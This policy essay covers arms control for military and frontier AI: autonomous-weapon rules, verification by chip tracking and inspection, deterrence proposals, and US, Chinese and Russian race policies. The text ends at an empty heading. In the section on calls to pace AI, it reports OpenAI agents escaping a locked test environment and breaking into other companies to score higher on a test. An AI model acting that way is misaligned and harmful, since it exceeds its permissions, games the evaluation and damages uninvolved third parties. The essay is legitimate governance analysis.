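A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would leave armies more freedom. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for a ban covering weapons that do so by design or in practice (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Investigators could apply this rule more easily than a standard of "context-appropriate" control. If an autonomous munition had chased a lone person across a field, they wouldn't need to judge whether the search area was small enough. However, the list of targets is also software, and an army could say that its munition was aiming at a lorry, not the driver. The words "in practice" would answer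 that defence only if such deaths formed a pattern.

Requirements to test and review weapons are meant to catch mistakes. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether new weapons are lawful. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) says the Pentagon's directive adds software checks and realistic trials. A review may find that a munition mistakes ambulances for military lorries, a fault the army itself would want to know about. But a review is unlikely to expose deliberate cheating, because the army reviews its own weapons and can keep the results secret. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes tying each review to a registered version of the software, so that a later update could at least be identified as unreviewed.

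Gubrud and Altmann hoped in 2013 that the large trials needed for powerful autonomous weapons would be hard to hide. The war in Ukraine has weakened this argument, because an army can now test new software at the front, among thousands of ordinary drone flights.

### A disputed strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Schwarz and Dorsey, citing *The New York Times*, write that AI reportedly chose where and when to strike. The newsletter AInauten's *The three words that will decide whether robots can kill people* cautions that this account rests on analysis of wreckage by one side in the war.

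The drone could have reached the petrol station in at least three ways. A planner could have entered the coordinates before launch, a pilot could have picked out the station on a screen, or the software could have found it unaided. The drone acted as an autonomous weapon only if the software found it. Any evidence would be divided between the two sides.

| Evidence | Likely holder | What it could show | What it would leave open |
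|---|---|---|---|
| The drone's computer and memory | Ukraine | Whether the software could choose targets, and perhaps what it did | Whether outsiders can trust how Ukraine handled it |
| Radio recordings | Ukraine | Whether the drone was in contact with a pilot | Whether a silent drone was following coordinates |
| Camera footage and witnesses | Police, residents, news media | Whether the drone circled before diving | Whether a pilot made it circle |
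| Mission orders and console recordings | Russia | Whether a person chose the station | Whether Russia altered them afterwards |
| The crew's testimony | Russia, unless Ukraine captures them | What the crew intended | Whether they are telling the truth |

*Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) recommends this kind of investigation after the event, drawing on drone forensics. Investigators can establish what a drone could do more reliably than what it did. A log showing that the software selected the station, with no coordinates entered beforehand, would be strong evidence, especially if a neutral laboratory had copied the memory soon after the strike. However, the log may not survive the explosion.

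If Russia had joined a treaty that required sealed records, it would have to produce a record that matched a code from that minute or explain why there was none. Without such a treaty, Russia can stay silent, and its silence would not prove much.

Much of the blame for killing civilians at a petrol station doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine chose the target, because the killing may be unlawful either way. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) notes with approval that the Geneva draft of March 2026 still recognised that responsibility cannot pass to machines. But it might never be clear whether Russia would have broken a rule on autonomy.

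### Whether a rule that nobody can check is worth having

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) argues that an arms control agreement is only as strong as the means of verifying compliance. If nobody can check, an enemy that breaks the agreement can fire first while an honest army waits for its operators' approval. Altmann agrees that fear of this could lead even honest states to keep forbidden weapons in secret. He also quotes the American AI commission of 2021, which called arms control for such weapons "currently technically unverifiable" but wanted research into how to verify it.

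In 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed a declaration on military AI, but the United States and China did not. A *Beijing Daily* reporter said their reasons included the difficulty of verification and the fear of free-riding, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. This is the reporter's interpretation and may not reflect either government's reasoning.

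Altmann says governments have also sometimes used verification as an excuse to avoid arguing openly against arms control. Verification was one of the main points in dispute when the US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. The US National Academies published studies of the technical problems in 2002 and 2012, but the United States still hasn't ratified the treaty.

Defenders of unverified rules reply that much of the law of war has no inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding bullets, on fragments that X-rays can't detect, and on blinding lasers, all of which states regularly respect. Those bans are easy to follow because armies have little use for such weapons. The duty to spare soldiers who surrender is harder to follow, since guarding prisoners is a burden. Yet even without inspectors, armies put the duty in their manuals, teach it to recruits and sometimes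 prosecute soldiers who break it.

A rule requiring human approval could work in the same way. Officials would write it into contracts, and engineers would build the approval step into the munition. A commander who wanted to remove the step would have to order someone to do it, which would create witnesses. Gubrud and Altmann propose requiring soldiers to refuse and report such orders. Public disapproval may also affect states that stay outside a treaty. AMC Insights (2026) argues that the norm created by the Oslo process, which led to the ban on cluster munitions, has harmed the reputations of those who use them.

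This reply works better in peacetime than in war. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Fear of that response keeps most armies to the rules, but the response depends on noticing the violation. Soldiers can recognize a gas attack, but they can't tell whether a pilot approved a drone attack. Their army might therefore leave real violations unanswered or retaliate for imaginary ones. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler answered with the Blitz. A pilot's mistaken drone strike could set off a similar sequence if the other side believed that software had chosen the target.

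Verification can be adequate without catching every violation. Mittelsteadt quotes the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who thought it enough to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. By that test, a few munitions on the wrong setting hardly matter, but a swarm of a thousand would matter, and its shortage of operators would also be the most obvious. Sealed records that arrive a year later would fail Nitze's test in a short war, though they might still deter an army that expected to answer for its conduct afterwards.

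### What states could check and what they would have to trust

States could check limits on size, endurance and payload before a war by inspecting the weapons. They could often use evidence outside the attacker's control to establish where and when a strike took place and what it hit. To find out whether a person approved the strike, they would need sealed records and the suspected army's cooperation. They would have to trust any promise not to keep autonomous software in reserve, with spies and informers to help check it.

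Armies are least likely to accept the limits that are easiest to check, because those limits would also take away piloted drones. Most of the restrictions in the Geneva draft can be only partly checked. Outsiders can see that a munition struck a village, but not the perimeter its commander set. Requiring such settings to be sealed at launch would make the draft's limits on area and duration much easier to check, and would reveal less to an enemy than an inspection of the code.

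## Proposals to control advanced AI as nuclear or chemical weapons are controlled

A ban on munitions that choose their own targets would restrict armies but not most civilian software. Some researchers and company executives want much broader limits on how capable any AI may become, whoever builds it and for whatever purpose. These limits would mainly affect companies that train general-purpose models, long before anyone decided whether to use a model in war. They would also need different inspectors, because software that finds a tank can run on an ordinary processor inside a drone, whereas training the most capable models takes many thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town.

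### From an atomic agency to "pacing"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had also published the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, called on AI laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That May, three leaders of OpenAI, which made GPT-4, proposed an international authority for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The authority would inspect the largest projects and test whether they met safety standards. Other writers, reviving the idea behind the American Baruch Plan of 1946, wanted to give an international body a monopoly on the most advanced research. Rendall and colleagues trace many such proposals to earlier plans for controlling nuclear weapons. Governments did very little about these AI proposals. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2023, they agreed only to hold more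 talks about AI, an outcome that McNamara calls "nebulous".

Aaron Scher and colleagues later drafted a complete treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, the individual calculations chips perform. GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about twenty times as many, so the treaty would have banned its training.

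In the summer of 2026, AI companies themselves took up the idea. In June, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, called for a globally coordinated agreement to slow or temporarily pause work on the most advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said that companies might have to "pace" AI development to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

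A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One version lists 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories warned that their companies might soon automate AI research, and that models might then improve faster than people could understand or control them. They said every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing this work.

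Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that these tools would be used only if a slowdown became necessary. The signatories did not ask for a pause, suggest a limit or say who would enforce one. Those omissions probably made it easier for people from rival companies to sign, but they cover most of what governments would argue about.

In September, Amodei (2026) made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each company would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, and Amodei committed Anthropic to doing so. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, if they could verify it. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time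 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed the call, but policymakers were divided. A slowdown that applied to everyone could also protect the companies already in the lead, so they have a stake in supporting it.

### Why capability might be worth limiting

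The case for limits rests partly on harm that crosses borders. The companies that OpenAI's agents broke into had no part in the test. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable but no better behaved swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's forecast. A country that banned such experiments would still be exposed to those run abroad.

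*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an insecure system that makes it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction. If one country avoids building such a system but another builds it, the first falls behind and is hardly any safer. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not prevent such a disaster, because it could begin with a civilian product.

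Supporters of limits add that a race could leave even the winner worse off. *Against racing to AGI* makes this case for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most mental work, by revising the usual account of the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that account, a country scores 4 for racing alone, 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for a two-sided race to 1, because haste makes a catastrophe more likely. They lower the score for racing alone to 3, because a rival could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres before the leader gained decisive power. They raise the score for mutual restraint to 5, because cooperation and deterrence would reduce the remaining dangers.

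With these final values, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in three chance that its rival will too. Before the last change, however, racing was at least as good as restraint whatever the rival did. The conclusion therefore depends on how much safer cooperation would make the world, which in turn depends on whether either country could cheat unnoticed.

Cheating would be difficult while advanced AI needs chips that very few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes this bottleneck. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Nobody could build a secret factory for such chips today, so inspectors could count new chips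 as they left a few known plants.

### How the checks would work

The first step would be to register chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry in which owners record their chips and the chips' locations, and update the record with every sale. Officials would track each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine methods that the United States could introduce in about a year to check where exported chips are, who is using them and for what. They suggest that the same methods could help to monitor an international agreement. However, such an agreement would also require the United States to let other countries check American chips, which export controls do not.

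Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would then monitor the data centres through tamper-proof cameras, devices on the chips and in-person visits. If these methods could not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. The treaty could also limit how fast chips exchange data. This would hamper training more than ordinary use, because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering users' questions requires much less data exchange.

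Inspectors would also need evidence that a permitted training run had stayed within its limit, for example 10²⁵ operations. The company would declare its code, its data and the size of the run, and save copies of the unfinished model at intervals. Inspectors would choose a few intervals at random, repeat the training between one copy and the next on computers that both sides trust, and check that they get the same result. This would show that the declared training took place. To find out whether the chips did anything else, inspectors would compare the total declared work with the amount the chips could have done, estimated from their electricity use.

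Researchers have not finished developing these techniques. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates cryptographic proof of training as still needing research. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a less demanding method, in which a program runs alongside the training and produces a record that outsiders can check with little access to private information. But the method depends on the company being unable to forge or alter that program, which is a large assumption if the company's government is helping it cheat.

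Baker and colleagues would therefore combine six verification methods that fail in different ways. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage. Many of the technical methods do not exist yet or have not been tested against a serious attempt to defeat them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were.

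### What inspectors would miss

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into watching known chips, registering new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect inspectors to manage the first two tasks for large projects, but not always the third. They measure the size of a data centre by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. The table shows their findings on detection and how long a hidden centre of each size would take to exceed two proposed limits. These times are based on each chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

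| H100 equivalents | Outward signs | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very large site, difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | Industrial cooling equipment on a fairly small building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like a hospital's | 1 month | 79 years |
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 790 years |

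Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined would set a limit of 10²⁷ operations, which is fairly easy to police because breaking it within a year takes an enormous site. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ is much harder to police, since a data centre that looks like a hospital from above could break it in a month. Better algorithms keep reducing the number of operations that a dangerous model requires, so a treaty would have to lower its limit over time, and eventually data centres too small to find could break it.

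Existing chips are already hard to track. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but it identified the buildings for only 15 percent, in a search confined to large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that after a closer search about a million chips might remain unaccounted for, enough to fill a hundred data centres of 10,000 chips each.

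The evidence on how well satellites can detect data centres is thin. One analyst's program for finding them in satellite images detected every site in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They could not rule out that a government could hide a centre with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

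The study lists other gaps in its coverage: ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards; legal, commercial and political objections to inspection; what would happen after a violation; and how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. The last gap is probably the most serious, because Coe and Vaynman found that agreements between rivals often fail because of what inspectors would see.

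A secret data centre could also be used for research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that inspectors who watch only declared chips cannot stop people elsewhere from inventing better algorithms. Inspectors might also mistake forbidden work for permitted work if a company, or an AI model, disguised it. Even so, the checks would keep new methods off the largest sites, where those methods would have the most effect.

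### Inspectors and secrets

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe object that inspectors would see too much. Their paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The editors report that the contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI.

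Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where the civilian and military versions of a technology look alike and both are used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Unlike an inspector at a nuclear plant, one who examined a general-purpose AI model closely enough to determine its purpose might see its algorithms, its training data and the weaknesses of any weapon that relied on it. They therefore think an "IAEA for AI" would not work for such models.

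This objection is stronger against inspecting models than against counting chips. A limit on training would apply to civilian and military models alike, so inspectors would not need to know what a model was for. They would still learn things a government might want to hide, such as the locations of data centres, which an enemy could bomb. Cryptographic methods could let a company prove that it had kept to a limit without revealing its model, but researchers have not finished developing them.

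Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" instead. Leading states and companies would agree to make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI, perhaps by putting a cryptographic mark in every military system or running it on separate hardware. They would withhold advanced military AI from countries that did not adopt the same standards. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid losing markets.

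Such standards might help inspectors enforce limits on autonomous weapons but would do little to prevent an accident with a civilian model. Vaynman and Volpe also accept that the cartel could work only if cheating brought a small, short-lived advantage. A race narrative that exaggerates the benefits of winning would therefore damage the cartel as well as a treaty.

### Whether a treaty would favour China

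Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They expect that American law would force American companies to obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They also argue that China is behind in models and chips and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They want the United States to move as fast as it can and to deny China chips, manufacturing tools, software and skilled people.

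Because the legal systems differ, a treaty would need inspections as well as promises. Dodge and Hochberg call effective inspection almost impossible, because the same model can write both a legal brief and a fraudulent email. (They say Claude wrote most of the section that contains this argument.) Their argument is a good reason not to write a treaty that depends on how people use a model, but it applies much less to a limit on the size of training runs.

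They are partly right about catching up. Such a limit would let a country below it keep improving until it reached the limit, while the leader would have to wait. The leader might lose its advantage, but the follower could not overtake it without cheating. Their evidence that China wants limits on capability is also weak. They describe China's July 2025 proposals as calling for international cooperation, shared technology and a world AI organisation. A government could support all three and still build more capable models.

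Dodge and Hochberg recommend export controls instead of a treaty, but both depend on tracking chips. They argue that nobody could enforce AI arms control, citing a fraud case in Singapore over servers containing restricted chips, and Chinese organisations that sought access to such chips through cloud services. Smuggling and cloud access would undermine export controls as well, yet Dodge and Hochberg think that strict controls could preserve the Western advantage for as long as ten years. If officials can track chips well enough to keep them from China, they can probably track them well enough to catch many large violations of a treaty. Export controls have the advantage of not needing China's consent, but they also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which would make a later treaty harder to verify.

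Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an agreement with inspections and penalties need not rely on trust in a rival's good intentions. They concede that few people have proposed penalties strong enough to change a major power's behaviour, and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. Sanctions would be a weak threat against a government that expected superintelligence to make it immune to them.

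### Deterrence without a treaty

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage. Schmidt had chaired the American commission that called for winning the AI competition. Under the plan, which the three call mutual assured AI malfunction, a state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. States would not have to sign an agreement or admit inspectors.

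To carry out the threat, a state would have to know what each data centre was training, which is much of the information a treaty requires, but it would have no inspectors to provide it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a government might fire missiles at a data centre because of a false suspicion. The danger would grow if companies learned to stop hackers and saboteurs, since missiles would then be the only threat left. They also doubt that deterrence could last, because better algorithms would eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. But they do not reject deterrence, because it might delay the most dangerous systems long enough for states to agree on something better.

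Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. A doubtful but not empty threat is especially dangerous, because a rival may test it when the country making it intends to carry it out.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House volume, thinks stability depends on what leaders believe about AI as well as on what it can do. He advises the leading country not to oversell the military power of AGI if its rival is already insecure. He adds that the American government could do little to lower expectations, because companies seeking investment have strong reasons to raise them. If he is right, the claims companies make to attract investors could also persuade a foreign government that it has to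 attack before it is too late.

### How far the nuclear and chemical comparisons hold

McNamara's paper compares nuclear arms control with the control of AI and finds some of both possibilities in its title, "transferable lessons or false equivalence". The comparison is clearer if chips and models are treated separately.

| | Fissile material | Listed chemicals | AI chips | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
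| What inspectors can count | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Tonnes made, used and sold | Chips, if officials register them at the factory | Very little, because a model is a file |
| Civilian use | Power stations, research and medicine | Widespread, except for agents such as sarin | Most uses | Most uses |
| Producers | A small number of states and firms | Thousands of plants | Very few firms at the hardest stages | A few leaders and many followers |
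| Ease of copying | Each bomb needs more material | Recipes are known, but each batch needs ingredients and equipment | Extremely difficult | Easy for anyone who has the file |
| Cost of inspection | Moderate, and reveals few unrelated secrets | Moderate, with rules to protect trade secrets | High at large sites, because inspectors must stay | Very high, because code and data are secret |
| Agreement that it is abhorrent | Strong against use, weak against possession | Strong against use as a weapon | None | Only for some uses |

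The comparison with fissile material works fairly well for new chips, which are physical objects that a few suppliers make by a process that is hard to hide. McNamara suggests that governments could track them as they track weapons-grade uranium. The comparison is weaker once a model has been trained. Every nuclear bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, but a company needs its largest collection of chips only for training, and anyone who steals the trained model can run it on far fewer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI companies cannot currently prevent theft by a capable state, so a treaty would need rules on security as well as on training.

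Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, which distinguishes fuel for most power stations from material for a bomb, but the same AI chip can train a permitted model or a forbidden one. Chemical controls are a better precedent, because the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts listed chemicals according to their purpose and quantity. An AI treaty could copy the convention's declarations, routine inspections and protection of trade secrets. But the quantity of a nerve agent is a good indication of the harm it could do, while the number of operations in a training run is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Baker and colleagues accept that inspectors could confirm compliance with a technical rule without showing that the rule made anyone safer.

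Neither comparison provides a reason for states to give up AI. Horror helped to produce the bans on gas and blinding lasers, but most people who use AI find it useful. McNamara thinks a treaty might create a stigma against especially dangerous kinds of AI, but expects states to struggle to agree on which kinds those are. A particular act, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, would be easier to stigmatise than capability in general.

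Timing is another reason not to copy the nuclear system closely. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force about 25 years after the first atomic bombs, and it has to last for as long as states can make them. Limits on chips could not last that long. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. But Amodei wants only an extra year or two for safety research before models reach critical levels of capability. A temporary limit on the largest training runs could provide that time and would be easier to verify than a permanent limit on AI in general.

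If states cannot agree even on that, Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing methods for keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such sharing requires no inspectors, because each country is safer if its rival keeps control of its own systems. It could still do harm if safer methods encouraged both countries to build more powerful systems sooner.

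## National race policies in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. According to Transformer, its first line states that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". The 2021 commission had given similar advice, but it was now official policy. The plan called for removing regulations, building data centres faster, discouraging states from passing their own AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially the Department of Defense. Most of this has little to do with weapons, so the plan alone is weak evidence that the race narrative changed American weapons policy. The Pentagon's decisions over the following year are better evidence.

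### The Pentagon and Anthropic

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy for the armed forces. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how closely an AI system does what people intend. Hegseth told the armed forces to trade safety for speed, as the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model do.

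Hegseth also ordered that suppliers let the armed forces put their AI models to "any lawful use", as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused, and the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes the resulting dispute. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had each held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025. Anthropic was reportedly willing to relax its terms, except those on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth then had the company designated a risk to the military supply chain and barred defence contractors from working with it.

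Anthropic sued in March. A district court blocked the measures on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court refused the company's request to suspend them. The Research Service interprets this refusal as undoing the first ruling.

The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing over who decides when a model is reliable enough to run an autonomous weapon. Anthropic didn't object to such weapons in principle. Amodei said that they "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's models were too unreliable to run them. The Pentagon isn't publicly known to use Claude, or any comparable model, inside an autonomous weapon.

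In 2025 Anthropic had told the White House that it supported the effort to strengthen American dominance in AI, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), so the dispute was not over whether there is a race. A company can evidently want its country to win and still refuse a particular use of its product. But other suppliers could now see how a similar refusal might hurt them.

### The directive on autonomy in weapons

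The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is the closest thing the United States has to a rule on them. Under the 2012 version, three senior officials had to approve a new lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. They could approve any weapon that met the criteria, and the department could waive the procedure in an emergency. Many people have nonetheless misread the directive as a ban, and Gubrud (2015) recalls a headline that presented it as a promise that a human would always decide when a robot kills.

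The January 2023 revision kept this structure. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who by then ran the responsible Pentagon office, called it "not a major policy change", Breaking Defense (2023) reported. The revision dropped the word "human" from the definition of an autonomous weapon. The 2012 definition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, described a weapon that attacks without further intervention by "a human operator", which became "an operator" in 2023. The meaning stayed the same because the new text defines an operator as a person.

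The review applies to any weapon with an autonomous mode, so a loitering munition that can attack without an operator's consent needs approval even if the army plans to use only the mode that requires consent. It would not need approval if it were built without the autonomous mode. The directive also exempts some defensive weapons that a person supervises, such as a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, and systems that use non-lethal, non-physical means against equipment.

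For the remaining weapons, officials must verify that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will stop or ask for instructions if it can't. Lawyers review the weapon, and testers try it under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to deceive it. A substantial change in what the weapon may attack, such as from tanks to lorries, requires a new review. The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need".

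US policy does not require a person to approve each target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the required human judgment can consist of assessing the situation and deciding to launch the weapon. It adds that senior officials have said the United States may be compelled to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do. This is the reasoning of a security dilemma, and it applies whether or not anyone wins a race for AI.

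The reasons for revising the directive have changed more than its text. A former member of the office that rewrote it said in War on the Rocks that the 2023 revision was meant partly to correct the mistaken belief of many people in the Pentagon that autonomous weapons were forbidden. The war in Ukraine had also shown how easily jamming disrupts piloted drones.

In June 2026 Trump gave a different reason in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The memorandum's stated aim is "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". It says that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI while competitors deployed autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". It names no competitor and gives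 no example, but this reasoning still makes its call for speed part of a race narrative.

The same memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor and correct a system. It also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, describes this provision as largely a response to the Anthropic dispute.

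The new directive was due by 3 September, but three months later there was still no public sign of it. A revision may already exist, because the Pentagon has to tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days, but not the public. Until someone can compare the old and new texts, it will be unclear whether the race narrative has loosened the American rules or only changed the reasons officials give for them.

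### What Congress and the Pentagon did next

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the dangers of a hasty revision. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would protect troops, allies and partners if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. His office listed some of the questions, including one that is also an argument about competition but supports caution. He asked whether the Pentagon had considered that an enemy might deliberately cause an accident with an autonomous weapon to turn a host country against American bases.

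The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. Democrats had written most of the relevant text, and the Republican majority accepted it. The draft would turn the directive's reviews into law, require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and forbid AI from deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also require the armed forces to keep records of how a weapon selected its targets. Foreign inspectors would need the same records if a treaty allowed inspections.

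Liang notes that the Senate committee's draft set rules for the weapons but also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and that the office meant to check the testing faced a budget cut of two-thirds. The House version was vaguer and left more to the Pentagon, so it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would survive.

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. According to a 30 November memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin operating by 1 October. The memo also says Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation.

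Despite its name, the command is mainly about fielding large numbers of cheap drones. It aims to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", meaning that fighting should cost the enemy more than it costs the United States. Hegseth named the project after the Battle of Agincourt, where English longbows beat armoured French knights. People still pilot most cheap drones, and the case for them comes more from the war in Ukraine than from any forecast about AI. The Senate committee had also recommended a command for robotics. But an organisation meant to field such weapons quickly will probably oppose limits on them, whatever the reason for creating it.

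### What China says and what it builds

Chinese leaders also talk about AI as a contest. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling the Communist Party's Politburo in 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". In April 2025 Xi urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software, but also warned of unprecedented risks. In the party's newspaper, the computer scientist Gao Wen called AI the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". This language is close to that of American officials, with more emphasis on self-reliance.

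At the United Nations, China presents itself as the party that wants restraint. In its 2021 position paper on military AI, it asked states, and major powers in particular, not to seek absolute military advantage through the technology. In July 2023 its ambassador told the Security Council that states should oppose the use of AI "to seek military hegemony", and accused "a certain developed country" of obstructing others' technological progress. In July 2025, three days after the American plan came out, China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

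Neither these proposals nor the ban China supports in Geneva, on weapons with five traits, would take any particular weapon away from the Chinese armed forces. Xi told the party congress in 2022 that China would speed up the development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the army displayed unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and large underwater craft. In October, Reuters reported that the state arms maker Norinco had built a military vehicle that uses a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and can carry out support tasks by itself.

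A military parade shows that the hardware exists, but not whether its software is allowed to choose targets. This is also unclear for the American programmes. The Pentagon publishes the procedure it would use to approve a weapon that chooses its own targets, while China has published nothing comparable.

### Russia's smaller contest

Since Putin's 2017 talk to students, Russian leaders have spoken less about winning and more about not being dominated. At a conference in Moscow in November 2025, Putin called reliance on foreign AI unacceptable and a question of sovereignty. Russia has few advanced chips and no company that rivals the leading American or Chinese developers of general-purpose models, so a promise to come first would not be believable.

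Russia's military programme is more serious. The Defence Ministry set up a department for AI in 2022, and in 2025 the army formed a separate branch for unmanned systems, a year after Ukraine did. Drones such as the V2U run on small commercial computers, so Russia can field them without leading the world in AI. Its wish for autonomous weapons therefore has a good deal to do with the war and very little to do with the race narrative.

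### Whether China is racing

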